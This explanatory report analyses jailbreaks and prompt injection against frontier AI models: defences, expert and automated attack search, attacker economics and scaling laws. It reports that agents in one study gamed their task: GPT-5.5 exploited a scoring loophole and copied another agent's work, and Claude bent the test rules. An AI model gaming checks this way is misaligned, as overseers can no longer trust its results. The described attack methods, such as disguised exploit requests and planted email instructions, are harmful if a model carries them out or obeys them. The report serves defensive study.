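OpenAI argues that missing almost a fifth of the hard cybersecurity cases matters less than it might seem, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If a monitor catches 80% of harmful steps and its misses are independent, a task with five harmful steps has a 0.2^5 chance of going undetected, or about one in 3,000. A universal jailbreak violates the independence assumption, because a trick that hides the first step will probably hide the others. OpenAI therefore worries much more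 about universal jailbreaks than about ones that have to be redesigned for each task.

OpenAI measured how much protection its classifiers add by testing them against the best universal jailbreak from its own automated attack search. With blocking off, Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With blocking on, the success rate was 10%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI used the result to improve its defenses. The zero applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about, so the 10% is probably a better guide to how the system would do against an unfamiliar attack of similar quality.

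### Bans, fixes and different versions for different customers

The remaining defenses depend more on the developer's control of the service than on the model's capability. OpenAI monitors accounts and can move suspicious ones to stricter filters, cut off their access to the most advanced biology and cybersecurity help, or ban them. Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity help to accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. Anthropic keeps records of all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests.

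All this makes trial and error harder for attackers. If an attacker needs 100 attempts to find a jailbreak and loses an account after every 20, the search takes five accounts, and each ban also gives the developer a record of what the attacker tried. A capable model can help review the records, but the developer could do all of this with a weak model too.

Developers can also repair a closed model after its release by retraining a classifier, changing a filter or replacing the model, and the old version disappears for every customer at once. Four private testing firms and AISI attacked GPT-5.6 before its launch, and OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked to block them. But these repairs are often quite specific, and AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

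Tiered access means giving different customers different versions of a model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, but Mythos went only to a small group of organizations in Project Glasswing, a program that gives defenders early access so they can find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also planned to let selected biology researchers use a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

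Fable's classifiers check for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When they flag one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so Opus initially handled most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to Opus.

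The fallback makes a strict filter less disruptive for users. A student who asks Fable about cell division may get an answer from Opus instead of a refusal. OpenAI similarly lets people retry a blocked GPT-5.6 prompt on a less capable model. A better second-best model indirectly improves protection, because users lose less when the best model is blocked and the developer can therefore block more requests to it.

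Tiered access also partly avoids the problem of ambiguous requests. A request to find a way into a computer network looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or from a security firm the owner hired. A model can't determine which from the text alone, but checking the customer's identity might settle it. OpenAI runs similar programs for security and biology, and individuals who want its most capable cybersecurity models must also secure their accounts more strongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows that the company kept the two-tier arrangement for its September models. However, a trusted customer can still misuse the access, or someone else can get the customer's password and misuse it.

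### How long experts take to break in

The developers ran or commissioned most of the tests above. The UK's AISI provides the main outside measurements, though it works closely with the companies. Its testers pose as attackers and record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as good as those from a similar model without safeguards.

Expert testers compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological misuse. They broke through the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known jailbreak. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. A novice would probably need much longer. The testers had succeeded against every system they had tested, including these two.

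Progress has also been uneven. In December 2025, Davies described one model that took AISI's team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreak times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

The comparison within one model is good evidence for AISI's view that investment in defenses explains most of the gain. The model was equally capable in both tests, so capability can't explain why one kind of request took 30 times as long as the other. The company had put far more work into defending against biological misuse, including extra classifiers. Biological misuse may also be easier to defend against. Fewer people have an innocent reason to ask about it, so a developer can block more requests without annoying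 many customers.

This agrees with the finding that capability and robustness are barely correlated across products. Still, investment and capability aren't entirely separate explanations, because training a model to reason about its rules requires a model that can reason, and probes work better when the model represents the meaning of its input accurately. The AISI results don't show how much the same investment would have achieved with weaker models.

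Newer results give little reason to think developers have solved the problem. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI made progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief first attempt before the model's launch, though an external bug bounty had produced none in over 1,000 hours. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. These jailbreaks worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, and did not seem to reduce the model's abilities.

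The times reported in 2025 ("over seven hours") and 2026 ("within hours") aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that defenses stopped improving. The 2025 figure concerned biology, where defenses are generally stronger. OpenAI also gave AISI unusually detailed information about GPT-5.6's defenses, including the exact wording of its policies, the monitor's reasoning and immediate notice of how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. An ordinary attacker has none of this and would presumably take longer. Davies said his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, so an hour of expert work probably achieves more in 2026 than it did in 2024.

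Even a defense that experts can always break may be worth having. AISI points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, so a dangerous ability will eventually appear in models with poor safeguards or none. Strong defenses on the leading models can delay wide access to it. During this delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", defenders can use the ability first and governments can prepare.

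### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 a dispute over a single bypass took Anthropic's most capable models offline for more than two weeks. Three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and quoted a US official confirming that the Commerce Department had sent it.

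The government cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company understood the government had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had presented their requests as ordinary software repair and got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

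Anthropic agreed that this bypassed its safeguards but said it was too minor to justify recalling a model. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases, since every developer's safeguards have similar narrow weaknesses. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical evidence.

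Katie Moussouris, a security expert who said Anthropic wasn't paying her, was also unimpressed by the finding. In a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she described the reported behavior as "the model working as intended" for defense. People who maintain software need to find its flaws before they can fix them.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. Anthropic wants Fable's safeguards to block work such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid. It also wants them to block high-risk professional work, such as developing exploits, until it can better verify who is asking. Debugging and the repair of known flaws should be allowed, and in between is low-risk security work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic blocks much of this low-risk work as a "safety margin", so that a request that slips past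 the classifier will usually be fairly harmless. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards only for work within this margin.

The government had some reason to be cautious, because when it first heard of the bypass, nobody outside Anthropic could easily tell whether the method worked only on simple flaws or also on the difficult ones that only Fable could find. But if other models on sale could do everything in the report, suspending Fable took little from attackers. It did take a useful tool from defenders, including those who had been using Mythos to secure software.

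The episode ended after Anthropic, working with the government, trained a new classifier in about two weeks. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also said that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned on July 1.

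The new classifier, meant to block the bypass, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. This was hard to avoid because the bypass looked like ordinary work. Blocking requests to build ransomware has almost no effect on honest users, but blocking disguised searches for simple flaws also interrupts people who are repairing their own code. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers little, the new classifier may have harmed the product more than it improved security.

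Anthropic then began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its draft rates each jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of its other scores.

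Under this scale, the severity of a jailbreak depends on what other models can do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. So as weaker models catch up, some jailbreaks of leading models become less severe without any work by the developer. The rule is a sensible measure of added harm, but it also supports Anthropic's side of the dispute, and it works only if someone can quickly establish what all the other models can do.

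### Attackers may be saving their best jailbreaks

Estimates of how well these defenses work depend on observed attacks. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post from July 2026, argues that the most skilled attackers may be holding back, because using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to find and fix. If better models are coming soon, an attacker might do better to keep a good jailbreak secret until it gives access to something more valuable.

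The post turns this into a simple model. Let h be the half-life of a jailbreak, the number of months after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Let τ be the number of months in which models double in capability, and Δ the number of months the attacker waits. The post assumes that each doubling adds a fixed amount to what the attacker can gain, so a jailbreak worth $100 today is worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting, compared with using the jailbreak now, is

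2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The left-hand factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the right-hand factor is what it would then be worth. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

Δ = h / ln 2 − τ

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. The post sets τ at about 4.3 months, based on estimates by the evaluation organization METR of how quickly the length of tasks that models can complete is growing. This gives the following results.

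| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | almost none | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

So waiting is worthwhile only if a secret jailbreak has a half-life of more than about three months, and the benefit is large only if the half-life is a year or more. METR's newer estimate of τ, from November 2026, is about 3.6 months, which lowers the minimum half-life to two and a half months.

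Nobody knows how long undisclosed jailbreaks typically last. The post mentions an estimate that undisclosed software flaws survive for about five years, but jailbreaks may well be shorter-lived, since developers replace their models and classifiers several times a year. OpenAI tests each new model against the jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Those tests won't include an undisclosed jailbreak, but someone else may find a similar one, or new training may happen to block it.

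The result also depends on the assumption that a jailbreak's value grows steadily, which the post acknowledges could be wrong in either direction. If the value doubled whenever capability did, the expected value after waiting Δ would be 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h). An attacker would then do best to wait indefinitely if the jailbreak's half-life h were longer than the capability doubling time τ, and to use it immediately if h were shorter, so a small difference in half-life could reverse the best choice.

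Attackers may also be less patient than assumed in the model. A criminal group might be arrested, lose its funding or find that a rival has already robbed its targets. If a jailbreak and the attacker's chance to use it each have a half-life of 12 months, the combined half-life is six months, and the best wait falls from 13 months to 4.4. An attacker who can use a jailbreak without revealing it may not need to choose between using it now and saving it for later. It is reasonably likely, according to the post, that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but the post offers no direct evidence that they are.

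If the people with the best jailbreaks have the least reason to reveal them, a low number of known attacks, or a bug bounty that produces no universal jailbreak, would be weak evidence of safety. That applies to the 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5. AISI's results are less affected because its testers try to find the best attack they can and report it. Its results could still overstate the protection if well-funded groups have better methods than AISI.

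Separately from stockpiling, the post argues that many skilled hackers may not have tried to jailbreak models yet because the models weren't useful enough to them. As models get better at finding and exploiting software flaws, more of these hackers will have a reason to try. A defense that took AISI seven hours to break could then face more and better attackers than it did in AISI's test.

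## How do attackers use capable models to search for weaknesses?

Finding a new jailbreak used to take a skilled person, but a capable model can now do much of the work in two ways. It can write the attack messages itself and change its approach when the target refuses, replacing the person who types prompts into a chatbot. It can also work as an agent that writes, tests and rewrites attack software, replacing the researcher who invents attack methods. Anyone can then use the resulting software on other targets.

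### The search loop

Attackers search for weaknesses in a loop. They propose some attacks, try them on the target, score the results and use the scores to revise the next proposals. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as the common structure of most attacks that adapt to a defense. A calculation, a language model or a person can make the revisions.

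Searching for weaknesses suits automation because each attempt is quick and produces a score. A program can keep the changes that raise the score and discard the rest, even if nobody understands why they helped. Much other research is harder to automate because it can take months to find out whether an idea works.

However, the search depends on accurate scoring. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) used language models to judge whether answers were harmful and checked the judgments against human labels. With a standard set of criteria, only about two-thirds of the flagged answers were actually harmful, because the judges often flagged answers that merely discussed a dangerous topic. Revised criteria raised this share to 91%. An attacker who used the standard criteria could easily have ended up with many useless answers.

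The score also depends on the attacker's access. Someone with the target's weights can run a gradient attack and get useful information even from failed attempts. A user of a closed service sees only the reply, so if 99 different attempts all produce the same refusal, they can't tell which came closest.

### Models that talk other models into harmful answers

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, *Nature Communications*, 2026) tested the first approach with four reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. An attacker received general instructions and one of 70 harmful requests, then talked to one of nine targets for ten turns without human help. Other language models scored the harmfulness of every answer, with a maximum score of 5.

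The study's best-known result is a success rate of 97.14%, which counts a request as a success if at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced an answer with the maximum score. This happened for 68 of the 70 requests. The rates for single targets are lower and vary widely, even though each one combines the results of all four attackers.

| Target | Requests on which some attacker got a maximum-harm answer |
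|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Only about 2% to 8% of individual answers, as opposed to requests, got the maximum score, depending on the type of harm. Counting answers understates the attackers' success, because a conversation that succeeds only in its last turn adds nine failures and one success.

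The targets all faced the same attackers, so the gap between 3% and 90% must come from differences between the targets. This fits AISI's view that robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into it.

The attackers differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 got a maximum-harm answer from at least one target on 90% of requests, and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or switched roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning ability is essential to these attacks, because a non-reasoning model with the same instructions got only four maximum-harm answers out of 900. This evidence is fairly weak because they tested just one such model, and Qwen3's poor results show that reasoning alone isn't enough.

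DeepSeek-R1 often stopped once it had succeeded, sometimes citing ethical concerns. This offers developers little reassurance, because people who have a model's weights can train this behavior out of it. The attacking models also showed little creativity and mostly used the kinds of persuasion suggested in their instructions.

Hagendorff and colleagues call the overall pattern "alignment regression", meaning that each generation of models can weaken the safeguards of earlier ones. They also tested a simple defense that added a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if the conversation had been moving toward harm. With this reminder, DeepSeek-R1 got the maximum score on only five of 900 answers. But they did not redesign the attack to get around the reminder or measure how many harmless conversations it would disrupt.

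### Agents that write attack software

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) tested the second approach in *Claudini*. They gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published attack methods, their results, and a program that tested new methods under a fixed computing budget. Each agent read the results, wrote a new method, tested it and started again. All the methods use the target model's weights to find a short piece of text that makes that model produce the attacker's chosen output.

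The agents developed their methods by trying to make small open models output random text. The researchers then used these methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model trained to resist such attacks. They tried to make it output one particular word instead of doing what the user had asked. The best agent-written methods succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82%, even after a conventional optimization program had tuned its settings. Outputting one word is harmless in itself, so the result shows how much control an attacker can get but not how much damage would follow.

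The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. On the practice task, the researchers measured how far each method was from forcing the chosen output, with lower numbers better for the attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 with the full library, but only 2.12 when it started with a single older method and an internet connection. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning published methods, and truly new ideas were rare. Panfilov and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound on what agents can do, partly because their setup required the agent to run a complete attack to test each idea. Current models are also considerably more capable than the ones they used.

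The open-weight Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Opus 4.6. Its best method scored 0.24 on new practice targets, compared with 0.26 for Opus, and it also reached 100% against Meta-SecAlign-70B. So an attacker doesn't need a closed model for this work, and a developer of closed models that bans people for attack research can't do much to prevent such attacks. GPT-5.5 did worse than both, although its best method beat all earlier methods.

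The agents needed some supervision. GPT-5.5 found a loophole in the practice task that gave it an excellent score without a better attack, and the researchers had to forbid its use. In another run, GPT-5.5 discovered a Claude agent working on the same machines and began copying Claude's solutions. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and started bending the rules of the test, which improved its practice score but not its results on new cases.

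The methods in *Claudini* need the target's weights, which closed developers withhold, but some attack-writing agents work without them. Gautam and colleagues at Microsoft had Opus 4.6 improve a program that writes jailbreak prompts, using only ordinary paid access to the targets. To measure the agent's contribution, they ran three versions against GPT-4.1. The attack success rate in the later rounds averaged 46% when the agent could only adjust numbers in the program, 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. The project's two finished sets of prompts cost $116 and took about 15 hours to produce.

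### Methods, attacks and explanations

When researchers say that an attack "transfers" to a new target, they can mean that someone can run the same software on the new target to get a new attack. They can also mean that the same attack text works on the new target without any further search.

*Claudini* is about the first kind of transfer. The agents developed their methods on small models, but the researchers still had to run those methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, using its weights, to get text that worked on it. Nobody outside the company could do this with a closed model, so an outsider would need the second kind of transfer, which is less reliable for attacks of this type. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried it, the success rate leveled off at 15%, even with more computing power on the small open model. Attacks in ordinary language seem to transfer better. One of the prompt sets from Gautam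 and colleagues' agent succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the best established set on models that the agent hadn't practiced on.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, tried to transfer an explanation of why an attack works. Before designing an attack, their research agent had to write down a hypothesis and the evidence that would refute it. One hypothesis was that a coding agent would accept a mere claim of ownership as permission for a privileged action. It would be refuted if the coding agent checked who the owner was. The research agent kept an explanation only after several tests had confirmed it.

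The targets were Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding products, and the research agent couldn't see inside the models. With one attempt per new case, the agent succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best competing search method. Its success rate ranged from about 76% on one benchmark to 23% on another. When an explanation discovered on one model was used against another, its success rate was, on average, 88% of that achieved by explanations discovered on the target model itself. Explanations therefore transferred much better than the optimized text in the 15% result, though the tests are too different for an exact comparison.

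Mao and colleagues come closest here to testing deployed products. They ran the real Claude Code and Codex software, but with three open-weight models (MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) instead of the Claude and GPT models that most customers use. They therefore didn't test the safety training or classifiers of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much a better attacking model helps. In one set of tests, the researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Qwen-3.7-Max as the research agent and kept the target the same. The success rate fell from 86% to 70% on one benchmark, from 38% to 34% on a second and from 59% to 53% on a third. If Opus is the more capable model, as seems likely, its extra capability added 4 to 16 percentage points.

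### How success grows with attempts

An automated attacker can try again when an attack fails. In one test in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), an attack on a Llama model without added defenses succeeded on 49.9% of requests at the first attempt and on 95.0% within 100 attempts.

That growth is slower than it looks. If every request had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, the attacker would succeed on more than 95% of requests within five attempts. The attacker needed far more because some requests produced a harmful answer almost every time while others hardly ever did, and repetition helps only with requests that sometimes work.

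To see the effect, let p be the chance that one attempt on a given request succeeds. If p is the same for all requests, the share that still hasn't succeeded after n attempts is

(1 − p)^n

This is an exponential decline, in which each attempt removes a fixed fraction of what is left. Now suppose that p varies evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. The average share that hasn't succeeded is then

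1 / (n + 1)

This declines much more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones behind.

| Attempts | Success if every request has p = 50% | Success if p varies evenly from 0 to 1 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 49.9% |
| 5 | 97% | 83% | |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91% | |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 99% | 95.0% |

The measured result is below both predictions at 100 attempts, so this model had more very hard requests than even the second formula assumes.

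Finding a better attack can raise the success rate of the first attempt and also make every later attempt more useful. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that success grows slowly, at a polynomial rate, with the number of samples when the attacker just repeats a request, but that adding a prompt injection can make the growth exponential.

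### Cost per success

*TRACE* (2026) gives a simple formula for the attacker's cost per success:

cost per success = average spending per request / attack success rate

Suppose one attack costs $8 per request and succeeds 80% of the time, while another costs $0.10 and succeeds 10% of the time. The first succeeds eight times as often, but it costs $10 per success, compared with $1 for the second. An attacker who wants as many harmful answers as possible would therefore choose the second, but one who needs a particular answer might have to pay for the first, because a cheap attack may work only on easy requests. *TRACE* also divides the cost of attacking a defended model by the cost of attacking the same model without the defense, which shows how many times more expensive the defense makes an attack.

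Many published comparisons of attacks don't account for the resources each attack uses. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that researchers often run each attack with the budget its inventors chose, so an attack can appear better just because it got more attempts.

Attacks with fairly close success rates can need very different amounts of computation, as Ehghaghi and colleagues show. Against the largest Qwen2.5 model they tested, the gradient attack had a success rate of 73% within ten tries, compared with 94% for the templates. But the gradient attack needed about 17 times as much computation to succeed on half of the requests.

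The attacker's compute budget can change which model looks safer. When an attacking model kept rewriting its requests, the ordinary version of Qwen3-4B resisted better than the safety-trained version at low budgets but worse at higher ones. Jailbreaking the safety-trained version also took up to five times as much computation for some kinds of harm as for others, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least. A developer who reported only the average would hide the weak protection against cybercrime.

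These figures measure computation on small open models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated costs in dollars for the leading closed models. The team at the research organization FAR.AI randomly combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 attacks and ran them in July 2026. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, four on weapons and one on cyberattacks.

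| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 attacks chosen by an expert | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | unknown |

The expert's attacks used the same techniques, but 77% were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random attacks. Knowing what tends to work therefore reduced the number of attacks needed per success by more than a factor of ten. If a capable model can learn what the expert knows, it could give a beginner much of the expert's advantage, although Timm and colleagues didn't test this.

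The zeros cover only attacks that the team fixed in advance. It left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because they cost much more to run. AISI did find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, using skilled people who could adapt their attacks. So the table shows that the cheapest kind of attack doesn't work on the two best-defended models, but that $58 is enough to find one that works on a competing model. An attacker who doesn't care which model gives the answer will choose the one that costs least to jailbreak.

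A newer model isn't necessarily harder to attack. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas they included at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

### Developers can run the search first

A developer can automate everything an attacker can, and with better access. The developer of a closed model has the weights, so it can run methods like those in *Claudini* on the model when outsiders can't. It can also see how close each attempt came to getting past a classifier, and it can keep testing without having its accounts banned. When it finds a weakness, it can fix it.

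OpenAI uses an automated attacker to test ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that reads web pages and acts for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the attacker is trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections before criminals do. In one demonstration reported by Tech Digest, the attacker planted instructions in an email, and the agent sent a resignation message instead of the out-of-office reply the user wanted. The attacker also found strategies that human testers had missed. According to TechInformed, OpenAI responded to a new class of attacks by releasing an adversarially trained model and tighter safeguards.

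It's unclear how much this helped. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to tell Tech Digest whether successful attacks had measurably decreased. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the company hoped to stay ahead through automated search and quick fixes.

Mao and colleagues used the explanations their research agent had found to write patches, such as a check for authorization before any privileged action. Together, the patches cut the attack success rate on one benchmark by 41 percentage points, to about 35%. The rate was about 14 points higher with the best general-purpose filter. But the researchers tested the patches on attacks they already had, and an attacker who knew about the patches would try something else.

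Nasr and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored an attack to each of 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Against two that work by rewording the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% to over 95%. Against Meta-SecAlign, which *Claudini* also broke, it rose from 2% to 96% on a test in which agents use software tools. Three of four filters let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

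The defenses failed because their designers had tested them against fixed collections of old attacks, or against general-purpose searches with small budgets. A developer that runs an automated search once, patches what it finds and declares the model safe would be making much the same mistake. According to Nasr and colleagues, the only kind of adversarial training found to make image classifiers meaningfully robust searches for new attacks on the model throughout training. Even that protects only against the types of attack included in the search. Howe and colleagues trained their models this way, which may partly explain the steady gains they saw.

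Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a large budget and did not try to measure how hard each defense was to break, so their results show only that the defenses can be broken. They acknowledge that a filter that fails against a tailored attack may still stop most casual attackers. The experiment also ended after the attack, so the 12 defenses could not be updated in response, whereas the developer of a closed model can retrain a classifier after seeing an attack.

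A developer has to notice an attack before responding to it, and automated search is fairly conspicuous because it takes so many attempts. After its own automated search beat deployed classifiers, AISI advised developers to look for suspicious patterns across their traffic instead of judging each exchange separately. An attacker can avoid most of this exposure by searching on an open model and trying only the finished attack on the closed one, but the attack may not transfer.

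Automated search also missed weaknesses that people found. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selection of the defenses, while the participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time. Search agents have improved since, but a developer who relied on automation alone then would have missed about a third of the cases in which people succeeded.

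Whether attackers or developers gain more depends heavily on whether they find the same weaknesses. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that similar tools lead to similar discoveries, which helps the defender. Some evidence supports this. Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.6 independently arrived at the same central idea for their best attack methods. Mao and colleagues sorted their agents' explanations into eight families, and one family appeared in 15 of 18 settings. But when Panfilov and colleagues ran Opus twice against an open-weight safeguard classifier, the two runs produced very different algorithms, both of which beat earlier methods. In Mao and colleagues' study, pairs of settings that differed only in the coding product and the research agent shared about half of their families on average. A developer's search would therefore probably find many, but not all, of the weaknesses that an attacker's would.

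## Who gains when attacking and defending models improve together?

Better models help both sides, so the effect of a year's progress depends on how attack success changes with the capability gap, which is the attacking model's capability minus the target's. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) measured this relationship and found that attackers do better as they become more capable, but much worse once the target is more capable than they are. If this holds generally, equal progress on both sides favors neither, and attack success depends on how far attackers trail their targets.

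### More than 600 pairs of models

Panfilov and colleagues paired 22 attacking models with 29 targets. They first removed the attackers' refusals, because a model that declines to write jailbreaks would look like a poor attacker whatever its ability. The attackers used four published methods (PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo) in which one model writes jailbreak attempts against another, with up to 25 attempts at each harmful request. The researchers measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

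The attackers' scores on the social-science questions predicted their success better than their scores on the science questions did. This makes sense for conversational attacks, since the attacker has to find a framing that the target will accept. It also suggests that a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model would be as an attacker should test how persuasive it is, as well as its ability in science.

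Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks far better than their capability predicted, so a model can be fairly weak in general and still be hard to jailbreak. Presumably Meta had trained these models to refuse unusually readily.

### From the gap to a success rate

Subtracting one test score from another would be a poor way to measure the gap, because a model that goes from 90% to 95% has halved its errors, while one that goes from 50% to 55% has removed only a tenth of them. Panfilov and colleagues therefore convert each score x to a logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

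logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The capability gap is then

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and their median curve for attack success is

logit(attack success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

For example, if an attacker scores 0.62 and a target scores 0.80, their logits are 0.49 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.90. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.34, which converts to a success rate of about 9%.

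| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap in logits | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.80 | −0.90 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.81 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 65% |

The attacker in the third row is much more capable than the one in the first, but it succeeds about as often because its target is also more capable. On this curve, the attacker's success rate depends only on the capability gap between the two models. Each logit added to the target's lead divides the attacker's odds of success by about 5.6.

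### What happens if attackers trail by a fixed time

Suppose that both sides improve by g logits a month, and that attackers always use models as good as the best targets were L months ago. After t months the target has gained gt logits and the attacker g(t − L), so the gap is

g(t − L) − gt = −gL

The time t cancels out, so the gap stays at −gL however long progress continues. Attack success also stays the same, though each success may do more harm. The table shows what the median curve gives for several values of g and L. The growth rates are assumptions, so the table is an illustration, not a forecast.

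| Attackers' lag | g = 0.05 | g = 0.1 | g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 5 months | 23% | 16% | 7% |
| 8 months | 19% | 10% | 3% |

With g at 0.1, shortening the attackers' lag from eight months to five raises their success rate from about 10% to about 16%, so they get 60% more successes from the same number of requests. Faster progress on both sides helps developers if the lag in months doesn't change, because each month of lead then gives them a larger advantage in capability. That benefit disappears if faster progress also helps attackers catch up sooner.

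The calculation also assumes that the target is always the newest model. A model that stays in service unchanged loses its lead as attackers improve. With g at 0.1 and a lag of eight months, attacks on such a model succeed about 10% of the time at launch, 31% after eight months and 64% after 16 months. The developer of a closed model can avoid this by retiring the model.

### How much targets differ at the same gap

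Targets vary widely around the median curve. Panfilov and colleagues also fitted a separate line to each target. Excluding the four early Llama models, the constant at the end of the formula ranges from −1.50 to 2.98. When attacker and target are equally capable, this corresponds to success rates from about 18% to 95%.

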